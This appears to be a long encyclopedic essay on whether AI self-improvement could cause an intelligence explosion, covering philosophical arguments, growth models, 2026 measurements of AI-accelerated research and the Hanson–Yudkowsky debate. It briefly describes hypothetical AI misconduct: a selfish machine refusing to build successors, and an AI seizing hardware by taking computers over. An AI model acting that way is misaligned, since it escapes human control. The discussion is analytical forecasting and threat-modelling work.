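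The AI researcher Drew McDermott made the same objection, that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined the series so that each machine surpasses its creator by at least a fixed amount. He is right about the definition, but it cannot guarantee that such machines will exist, so McDermott's objection is a reason to doubt that the series continues.

Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is a comparison between Turing and an average person. He considers the difference in their design abilities fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) replies that one example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, is weak evidence about whether returns would hold up over many generations.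 Fast growth often stops. A 1960 model extrapolated the growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Thorstad also thinks the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms seem right. Turing's computers also could not design computers, so the example does not include a single case of a machine designing a better one.

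A teacher in an audience at Berkeley suggested to Chalmers that the argument might apply just as well to teaching. If a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher, and teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, then a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone would expect that. A teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and all of them have to work with human brains. Perhaps machine design is different because designers can replace the hardware, but that claim about machines needs support beyond the form of the argument.

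None of the 26 responses focused on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers called this "a mild disappointment", since he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on that thesis.

An explosion of speed would not remove the need for the thesis. The two kinds of explosion can reinforce each other. If each machine is twice as fast as its creator and 10% more intelligent, the generations follow one another ever more quickly and the 10% gains pile up. But if the gains shrink so that scores only approach 2, even a billion generations in a second would not produce a machine that scored 2. Large gains can also come too slowly. Thorstad points out that intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which many people would not call an explosion.

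Speed could still matter without any gain in the quality of thought. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of scientists on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thinks it would be close to a superintelligence even if its algorithms were near the best possible.

### One quantity or many?

By Chalmers's count, about four of the 26 responses in the journal called the singularity likely and another eleven or so leaned that way. Three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected it outright, though only three of those seven discussed his premises in detail.

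Many critics doubt that intelligence is a single thing that could explode. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that the human point of view would distort any measure of intelligence people devised. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticizes Kurzweil and Bostrom for seeming to assume that all minds could be ranked along a single line, without discussing intelligence at any length. According to the blog post *The Singularity, Again*, the philosopher Ned Block suggested that human intelligence might be a "bag of tricks" that won't explode.

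Chalmers had anticipated this in 2010 with a version of the argument that doesn't rely on the idea of intelligence. It requires one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, since better programmers can write programs that are better at programming. It also requires a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first, such as scientific reasoning. So even if intelligence is only a collection of separate skills, an explosion could occur if one of them was the skill of creating new ones. This version is easier to defend but supports a weaker conclusion, because skill at programming might bring skill at science without bringing wisdom. Many of these abilities rise together in people, but whether they would in machines is an open question.

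The choice of scale is a more awkward problem. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that Walsh argued that growth can look fast on one scale and ordinary on another. Chalmers concedes that almost any measure on which his argument succeeds can be rescaled into one on which it fails. He answers that the measure has to match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, but ordinary usage does not settle whether one machine is 10% or 50% more intelligent than another.

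Critics face the same difficulty. Thorstad cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction, and concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. But each gain of 400 points in a chess rating multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by about ten, so linear growth in the rating means exponential growth in the odds. Neither the rating nor the odds measures how much better the program would be at designing its successor, which is the only ability required for the loop.

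### Room above human level

If human intelligence were close to the highest possible, there could be no explosion. Chalmers thinks it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had stopped near the limit. In Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a conversation with Dennett, he describes the hundred billion or so human minds that have ever existed as "the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds. Gradual improvement might get stuck at a design that no small change could improve, but a designer who saw a promising, quite different design could switch directly to it.

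Some objections use results from computer science. The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful mathematical class. Chalmers replied that superintelligence does not require one. If human brains are equivalent to ordinary computers, a mouse and Einstein are in the same class, and nothing suggests that Einstein is at the top of it.

McDermott appealed to the widely held belief that P does not equal NP, which means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Such problems would remain hard for a machine of any intelligence. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied in the 2012 book chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They agreed with McDermott about P and NP, but said that an explosion requires only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms people, not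 one that solves every problem quickly. Muehlhauser later reported that McDermott accepted this.

Muehlhauser and Salamon's own case relies less on a chain of ever better designs than Chalmers's does. They emphasise the practical advantages of software over brains: people can run software on more and faster hardware, copy it as often as the hardware allows, and edit it directly. Software would have these advantages even if each new design were only slightly better than the last, so a machine could get well beyond any human without the proportionality thesis being true. But more copies and more speed require more chips, and their argument does not show that growth would keep accelerating once the available chips were in use.

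All these replies make a ceiling at or just above human level look unlikely. They do not show how much higher it is.

### Harder ideas and more researchers

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of research on them fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so machines would face it too.

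Although ideas for improving chips got harder to find, progress continued because chipmakers spent far more money and hired far more researchers. In an intelligence explosion, the extra researchers would be machines, and each improvement in AI would increase their number or ability. None of Thorstad's examples has this feature. A new drug, for instance, does not increase the number or ability of drug researchers. Ord shows that growth can still explode in some models as ideas get harder to find, provided that the supply of research rises faster than the difficulty.

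This reply assumes that a thousand copies of an AI researcher are worth about as much as a thousand researchers. *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, defends the hypothesis against Thorstad and others. When Kirk-Giannini shared the paper on an online forum, readers questioned whether copies would be worth that much. One commenter pointed out that identical copies have identical blind spots. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine copying Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. Her copies could retrain and develop ideas of their own, whereas a laboratory that kept hiring people would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter agreed that a few copies of Ava would raise output roughly in proportion, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "literal groupthink factory". The two therefore disagree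 about very large numbers of copies, which an explosion would involve.

### A machine that does not want a successor

Good worried in 1962 that a selfish machine might refuse to design its replacement. Chalmers considers lack of motive the most likely obstacle. A machine might not want successors because its builders made it that way, or because it was intelligent enough to see that a successor would not be in its interests.

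The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any machine would seek more intelligence as a means to its goals. But a more intelligent successor would help only if it pursued the same goals. A machine that could not guarantee this would have the same problem with its successor that people have with the machine. Rewriting its own program might be no safer, because the changes could alter its goals. A machine that understood these risks might choose not to do either.

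It may not matter what the machine wants, however, if people are directing the work. Ord observes that leading AI companies increasingly talk about having AI do more of the design of its successors. In that case, people would have to decide to stop. He lists several ways they could, including enforced pauses and a monthly limit on capability gains. Chalmers once discussed the question with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They agreed that the US government would not try to prevent such research because, as Vinge had argued, a ban would only help others get there first.

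### Data, hardware and experiments

Other critics accept that a machine might want to improve itself but doubt that thinking would be enough. Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from a formula of Bostrom's:

rate of improvement = effort ÷ recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in step with intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in step with intelligence, the two increases cancel out, and intelligence eventually grows by about the same amount each year. Benthall correctly concludes that there would then be no explosion, but the machine would still become superintelligent if this growth went on for long enough.

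Benthall studies how recalcitrance behaves by looking at prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. In Bayesian statistics, a predictor begins with a prior, the probability it gives to each hypothesis before it sees any data, and updates it as data come in. A machine could make this calculation more accurate until it was exact, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It could not improve its prior just by thinking, because the prior is by definition what it believes before it learns anything. Any further improvement would need better data or faster hardware, which the machine would have to get from the outside world.

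Benthall's analysis makes it hard to believe that an isolated machine could reach unlimited intelligence by thinking alone, but it does not show how soon such a machine would have to stop improving. Perfect Bayesian calculation is far too slow for most realistic problems, and the approximations that machines use now could be far from the best that their hardware allows. A machine with an internet connection, or with people working for it, could also get more data and chips. Benthall himself says that his analysis is "not a decisive argument" against an explosion.

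Thorstad describes a related problem. If machines can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth at all, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. The remaining tenth might be mining, building factories or generating electricity.

Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, thinks experiments limit how fast an intelligent agent can make discoveries. In his simulations, an agent makes discoveries by testing hypotheses. More intelligence helps it choose which one to test, but doesn't shorten the test. With slow tests, even an agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 when each test took a hundredth of the time. Luuk also finds that a superintelligent agent could be at most nine times as fast as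 an ordinary one. But this limit depends on how he defines intelligence. It is the ratio of the two agents' intelligence scores, which he sets at 0.9 and 0.1 on a scale that stops at 1.

Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work. This matters because much of AI research is writing and testing software. However, testing an idea by training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Better researchers might need fewer of these experiments, but they would probably still need some.

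### The burden of proof

Thorstad argues that the claim of sustained, accelerating growth through several orders of magnitude is extraordinary, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has provided strong enough evidence for it. He does not claim to have shown that an explosion is impossible. His objection is persuasive against Chalmers's 2010 argument, because a single comparison between Turing and an average person cannot support a claim about dozens of generations of machines.

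Kirk-Giannini and Davidson respond partly by defending a weaker version of the hypothesis, which they argue is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for AI safety. A burst of progress that soon levelled off could be dangerous if it levelled off far above human ability. Good's first ultraintelligent machine would already be far above human ability, so people would have to deal with machines that far surpass them even if later improvements followed the series that never reaches 2.

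Good was therefore wrong to say "unquestionably". An explosion requires that there is plenty of room above human level, that the machines or the people in charge of them choose to continue, that data, chips and experiments can keep up, and that gains in ability do not bring smaller and smaller gains in the next generation. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves a version of this last condition for a model of Good's process in which improvements arrive at random. Luck affects when ability becomes infinite in the model, but whether it does depends on how fast improvements come as ability rises. If that rate levels off, ability almost certainly never becomes infinite. For real machines, the corresponding quantity is the returns to research once AI does the research, which people can learn only by measuring them.

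## Would self-improvement speed up or run down?

Good's argument contains no equations, so it doesn't show whether the loop would speed up or run down. Solomonoff's 1985 paper was an early attempt to provide them. As Ord describes it, the central model starts from Moore's law, here the trend for computing speed to double at regular intervals. If AI systems take over all the research behind this trend, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the series Chalmers later used, and computing speed in the model becomes infinite after four years. Solomonoff called this the "infinity point".

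Moravec showed in 1999 and 2003 that speeds don't have to double with each generation for the model to reach infinity in a finite time. If the second generation of machines is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times as fast, and so on, the generations take 2 years, then half a year, then two-ninths of a year, and infinitely many of them fit into about 3.3 years. But if the second is only twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast, and so on, the total time grows without limit, so the model never reaches infinity.

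The main reason to expect self-improvement to run down is that ideas get harder to find. Solomonoff's model leaves this out because it assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research.

The central question of Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is how much more intellectual work a mind gets back when it puts its intellectual work into building better minds. Yudkowsky called this the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". One of his examples was human evolution, which in a few million years produced brains three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, apparently without needing ever stronger selection for each further gain. He took this as evidence that returns to better brains did not fall steeply in that range. The evidence is indirect, because natural selection does not get better at improving brains as the brains themselves improve. Yudkowsky did not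 claim to have settled the question, and proposed that people on each side write down their return curves and check them against history.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the formula that Benthall later criticised, in which the rate of improvement equals effort ("optimisation power") divided by recalcitrance. At first the effort comes from people. After a point Bostrom called the "crossover", it comes mainly from the system itself, so more intelligence means more effort. If recalcitrance also halves whenever intelligence doubles, growth is much faster than exponential.

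The formula organises the question well, but recalcitrance can only be calculated by dividing effort by progress. The formula therefore fits any history of progress, and nobody can use it to predict future progress without assuming how recalcitrance will change.

### The growth equation

Most recent models use a single equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures how strongly the rate of progress depends on current capability. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate, which gives exponential growth. Doubling A more than doubles the rate if r is above 1, and less than doubles it if r is below 1.

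Suppose that k is 1 per year and A starts at 1:

| Exponent | A after 1 year | A after 1.9 years | A after 1.99 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| r = 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| r = 1.5 | 4 | 400 | 40,000 |

The three cases look fairly similar for the first year. By 1.9 years the case with r at 1.5 is far ahead, and at exactly two years it becomes infinite, because its doublings keep getting shorter. The first takes 0.59 years, and each later one takes about 71% as long as the one before. With r at 1, every doubling takes about 0.69 years. With r at 0.5, the first takes 0.83 years and each later one takes about 41% longer than the one before.

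Even when self-improvement "runs down" in this equation, A keeps rising. With r at 0.5, it reaches 36 after ten years. No value of r produces a ceiling, so the equation cannot describe the series from Good's argument that keeps rising but never reaches 2. Anyone who expects a ceiling has to add one to the equation.

Nobody expects a real infinity, because there are many possible ceilings. Ord lists several. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far below the best possible algorithm. The available training data may lack whole kinds of information. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and would face systems too chaotic to predict. The equation could still be useful if it held for part of the way. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until they run short of food, and a curve with r above 1 might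 similarly fit AI progress through a thousandfold improvement and then fail.

Some measures could reach infinity without anything strange happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at a set of tasks, that time is infinite, although the system may be no better at anything else. He thinks the same could happen to the "time horizon", a widely used measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take people. An infinite time horizon would mean that the system never failed at that kind of task.

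### Where the exponent comes from

Economists have studied how research effort turns into new ideas, and Ord uses their work to derive r. He starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is each one's productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating work or getting in one another's way. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only about 52%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, the growth rate that a team of fixed size can achieve falls by about 24% every time A doubles.

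With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this equation is always slower than exponential. AI changes this because A can also determine the number of researchers. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. So L equals C × A, and putting this into Jones's equation gives:

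dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the standard growth equation with r equal to 1 + λ − β. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, meaning the gain from extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the problems. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2 and the percentage growth rate rises by about 15% with every doubling of A. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.8 and the growth rate falls by about 13% with every doubling.

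Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that more intelligence brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems, had no numbers attached. This derivation replaces it with two quantities that researchers can at least try to estimate. But A now measures how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run rather than how intelligent they are, and Ord says the result is more precisely an efficiency explosion. He thinks it may understate what is possible, because the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

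Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use r for a different quantity, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the research effort behind it doubles. In Jones's terms this is λ divided by β. The two values above, 1.2 and 0.8 in Ord's version, become 1.5 and 0.75 in theirs. Both versions exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, so either can be used to tell whether progress speeds up. But putting one paper's r into the other paper's equation gives the wrong curve for how fast it does so.

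### How long each turn of the loop takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as though an AI system got slightly better every second and immediately used the gain. Real systems improve in steps. A company trains a model, the model helps with research for some months, and the company then trains another.

Ord shows that it makes a large difference whether improvement is continuous or comes in steps. In the example with r at 1.5, continuous improvement makes A infinite after two years. If the improvement arrives once a year instead, A is 2 after one year, about 4.8 after two, 15 after three, 76 after four and 740 after five. This is still faster than exponential, but A is finite on every date, because only a finite number of steps can happen by then and each adds a finite amount.

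A vertical rise therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Ord proves that this condition is necessary, and that the only other requirement is that capability has no upper limit. The size of each improvement hardly matters. If the generation time halves each time, capability rises vertically even if every generation adds the same small amount. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly to produce a vertical rise, even if each improvement is far larger than all the earlier ones combined.

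Real generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Rewriting the software that gives a model its tools and instructions can take seconds. Improving the main training run takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that now print the most advanced chips could take decades. The shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. A model that keeps rewriting its own instructions but otherwise stays the same will probably soon run out of useful changes.

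Ord thinks growth would more plausibly go through phases. It would start out exponential, at the speed of human research. As AI took over the work, generation times would fall and the growth rate would climb, which would look like the start of a vertical rise to anyone living through it. Once generation times could fall no further, growth would become exponential again at a much faster, machine-driven rate, and later it would level off.

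This weakens the case for the most dramatic versions of the intelligence explosion but does little to make it safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, people would still have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

### Have returns to software research been high enough?

Whether λ is larger than β is an empirical question, which Eth and Davidson tried to answer from the history of software. They argue that soon after AI can do all of AI research, from choosing questions to testing new systems, companies could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. Progress would then be much faster, but it might slow later as the easier improvements ran out.

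To estimate the returns, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had become more efficient in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the research effort behind those gains had grown. They used the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. If efficiency doubles every year while the number of researchers doubles every two years, for example, each doubling of effort brings two doublings of efficiency. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown. In their model, AI progress would therefore keep accelerating after full automation, and AI could become dramatically more capable within months without new chips.

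The stand-in is the estimate's weak point. As their numbers grew in those years, researchers also got far more computing power for their experiments, which may account for some of the progress that the comparison credits to people. If so, the returns to research labour alone are lower than the estimate, possibly below 1. The past record also comes from human researchers, who differ from copies of an AI system in ways that could raise or lower the returns.

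Eth and Davidson discuss limited computing power as one of two main obstacles. With a fixed number of chips, AI researchers could think of more experiments than they could run. Suppose that labour and experiments count equally, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4 as before. If the number of AI researchers grows but the number of experiments doesn't, only half of λ, or 0.3, benefits from the feedback loop. Ord's r then drops from 1.2 to 0.9, which turns the explosion into a slowdown.

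They answer that better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of experiments, r goes back to 1.2. In the past, algorithmic progress has steadily reduced the computing power needed to reach a given result. But this helps less if the important experiments are the largest. A company that wants to know whether an idea works in its biggest model may have to train a model of about that size, and the biggest models keep growing.

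The other obstacle is that training a new model can take months. Here too, Eth and Davidson suggest that more efficient training could shorten each round, though they do not suggest that training time could fall for ever. Shortening the rounds works for a while, but Ord's point about generation times still applies.

### What researchers expected in 2025

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked researchers at leading AI companies and universities how they expected the automation of AI research to go. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven interviewees worked at frontier AI companies, four used to, and nine were academics.

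Seventeen of the 25 participants described a similar path, in which AI would first speed up coding, then handle parts of a research project under human direction, and finally run whole projects alone. One participant said that by the last stage people would be the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The participants disagreed about what would happen once AI could develop AI by itself. Those at the companies tended to take explosive growth more seriously than the academics did.

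The study is better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Only one in seven of those invited took part. Some were recommended as people who "might have thought deeply about this", and others had published on self-improvement, so the sample probably leaves out many researchers who think the subject is not worth an interview. Company staff see unreleased systems that academics do not, but they have also chosen to work at companies trying to build such systems. Either fact could explain the split between companies and universities, and the interviews cannot show which does.

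Of the 20 participants with a clear view, only a fifth expected companies to publicly release models that could do AI research, while half expected companies to keep them for internal use. Their main reasons were that release would help competitors and that computing power spent on customers could not go to research. If they were right, outsiders who measure progress only by public models will see an acceleration late or not at all.

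### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published figures on this question. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how they divide their computing power. Campbell (2026) reported the main result in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Claude is Anthropic's family of AI models.

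*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家, describes the method in more detail. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents for July 2026 and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. The AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and was not fully autonomous in any of it.

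That is a very fast rise, but it does not show how much research has sped up. If Claude did its 26% instantly and had no effect on the rest, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, so research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude took as long over its share as people had, and nobody used the time this freed up, research would not speed up at all. The speedup could also be larger than 1.35 times, because Claude may speed up the many tasks on which it only collaborates.

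Anthropic has met this problem itself. Claude produced so much code that human code review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Thorstad described this kind of limit, known as Amdahl's law. Thomas Kwa, whose conclusions some colleagues at METR dispute, has examined to what extent a rise in code output indicates a rise in research speed. If code that is quick to produce lets people test many more ideas, but they find good ones only about as often as before, output can rise sharply while progress barely changes.

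The share of tasks that are automated can also rise because people do more of a task once AI makes it easier. A team that used to run ten small tests a week by hand might have Claude run a thousand. Most of the team's tasks would then be automated, even if the extra 990 tests taught the team little.

A share also cannot exceed 100%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic's research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of 2027. Even if that happens, the speed of progress will then depend on the returns to research, which the share does not measure. The share does show how close research is to meeting the models' assumptions. Ord's derivation of r, for example, assumes that AI does all the research, but in August 2026 people still did or directed a large part of it.

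### Measuring the acceleration itself

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to measure whether AI progress has sped up. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including results from unreleased models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate applies to well-specified tasks and is based largely on an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that a true figure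 of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

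Doubling the pace of overall progress may require speeding up the researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure in three steps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

First, capability depends on both algorithms and the computing power used for training. If each used to supply half of the growth and only algorithms have sped up, algorithmic progress must become three times as fast for total growth to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. Second, algorithmic progress depends on both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments has not sped up, the gain in research labour must be the square of the gain in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Third, faster progress uses up the easier ideas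 sooner, so the gain in labour must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra arrives at roughly ten times and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker support than it looks. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey of its staff, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. The factor of ten also depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally.

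If Cotra's figure is about right, it partly supports both sides of the argument. Making researchers ten times as fast has only doubled the pace of progress, so the bottlenecks are large. But the pace has still doubled, and the AI responsible is still improving. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

METR's central estimate cannot show whether the speedup compounds. In the growth equation, a one-off doubling of the pace changes k from 1 to 2 and can leave r at 1. In the earlier example, A would then be about 45 after 1.9 years, instead of 6.7, but growth would still be exponential. For r to be above 1, the pace has to keep rising as AI gets better. METR compared the average pace in two periods, which is not enough to distinguish a one-off increase from the start of a continuing one.

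### The case for doubt

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, asked the sceptics' question in the title of a September 2026 essay, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* The question is fair, given the public record. Mowshowitz, who expects rapid acceleration, concedes that someone looking only at released models can see a single jump with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and no change in the trend before or after it. That jump could have an ordinary cause, such as an unusually large model. Anthropic may also tune its models more closely to the benchmarks it uses, which would make its progress look faster than it is. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4.

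The unreleased models are the main evidence against this reading. Mowshowitz points out that when they are included, progress continued at the faster rate after Mythos, which a single jump does not explain. As half of the interviewed researchers with a clear view had predicted, the evidence for an acceleration is held inside the companies. Sceptics therefore have to trust METR's judgement about data they cannot see or wait for the models to be released.

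Some earlier doubts now look weaker. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and soon reaching superintelligence. The essay *State of play of AI progress* argued that this would not happen. Mowshowitz considers the speed-up that METR measured to be several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. But the scenario's later stages depend on the acceleration continuing, so an early start does not confirm them.

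*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Even if automating AI research accelerates progress, superintelligence in every field may not arrive soon afterwards. Ord describes one way this could happen. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. AI researchers might become extremely good at improving AI on these problems but make much slower progress where answers can't be checked automatically. METR's estimate has the same limit, because it covers tasks with clear answers.

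This objection is strong against the claim that an explosion would produce a machine that surpasses people at everything, but weaker against self-improvement itself, because much of AI research is programming and experiments with measurable results. A system could speed up its own development and still be poor at history or diplomacy, at least for a time.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though some researchers saw "signs of life". Anthropic redacted the details of the possible bottlenecks, among other things.

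More data of the same kind would help, but Ord warns that no measurement over a limited period can prove that an explosion is under way. Even if capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, growth could still settle into a steady exponential. He suggests that companies report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training. If those times stopped falling, one of the main causes of the rising growth rate would probably be gone, and outsiders could see this without learning how the companies build their models.

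## Would one system pull far ahead of all others?

Self-improvement could speed up the whole AI industry together or put one system far ahead of all others. Early arguments for an existential catastrophe relied on one system pulling ahead. If a system went from unremarkable to overwhelmingly powerful in a few days, no rival would be strong enough to check it, and its developers would have had no chance to learn from the failures of a slightly weaker version. If many systems improved side by side over several years, people could learn from accidents and use some systems to restrain others.

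### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. The posts are collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for AI that very quickly improves its own abilities. Both expected dramatic change. Hanson estimated, by extrapolating from earlier jumps in growth, that the world economy might double about once a month.

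Yudkowsky began by comparing chimpanzees with humans. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's and has mostly the same design, yet four chimpanzees working together can't match one person. He guessed that human evolution had been a cascade, in which one improvement, such as better models of other minds, led to language, which led to further improvements. On this view, a modest change in design produced an enormous change in ability.

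Yudkowsky also thought that insights would compound inside an AI as they never had before. Scientists had improved their methods but kept the brains they were born with, whereas an AI could rewrite the code that did the improving. More hardware would help too. Brains in the human line took about five million years to grow fivefold, but he imagined a successful AI spreading onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, by renting computers or taking them over. He expected its abilities to grow fastest once it understood AI research as well as its makers did.

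Hanson answered with an imaginary company, UberTool, which improves a set of tools, uses them to improve the tools again, shares nothing, and then suddenly dominates most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of almost everyone. By the early 1970s the team had lost most of its funding, and it broke up. Hanson thought Engelbart had the key insights, but that useful tools also need thousands of small ones, which accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

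Hanson thought economic history supported this view. He counted three changes that had greatly raised the growth rate: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Humans displaced their nearest rivals, but the gains from farming and industry spread much more widely, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily. This gave him an answer to the chimpanzee example, since a manufacturer can copy a rival's machine in a way that chimpanzees could not copy a useful human gene.

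Yudkowsky replied that AI programs would be more like species than like manufacturers. If two programs with different designs each see an apple, they store what they learn in forms the other cannot read. AI researchers in 2008 did mostly start afresh with each new program, but Hanson thought this was typical of a young technology, which comes in many incompatible forms until commercial users settle on standards. Yudkowsky also argued that even if AIs traded improvements with one another, people could not install those improvements in their own brains, so humanity would be like a country unable to adopt any new technology. This is a serious worry, but it is about machines pulling ahead of people, which could happen without one machine pulling ahead of the others.

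The two met again in 2011 for an in-person debate at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that whoever came first in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry did in their time.

Yudkowsky named several outcomes that would count against his analysis. One was a self-improving AI that reached the level of a very clever person and then stayed there. Another was programmers pushing an AI smoothly past human level by their own efforts, without an explosion. A third was an economy of specialised AIs that traded skills and took off together, with no single one able to do everything a person can. Smooth, programmer-driven progress up to average human ability would also count against his analysis "to some degree".

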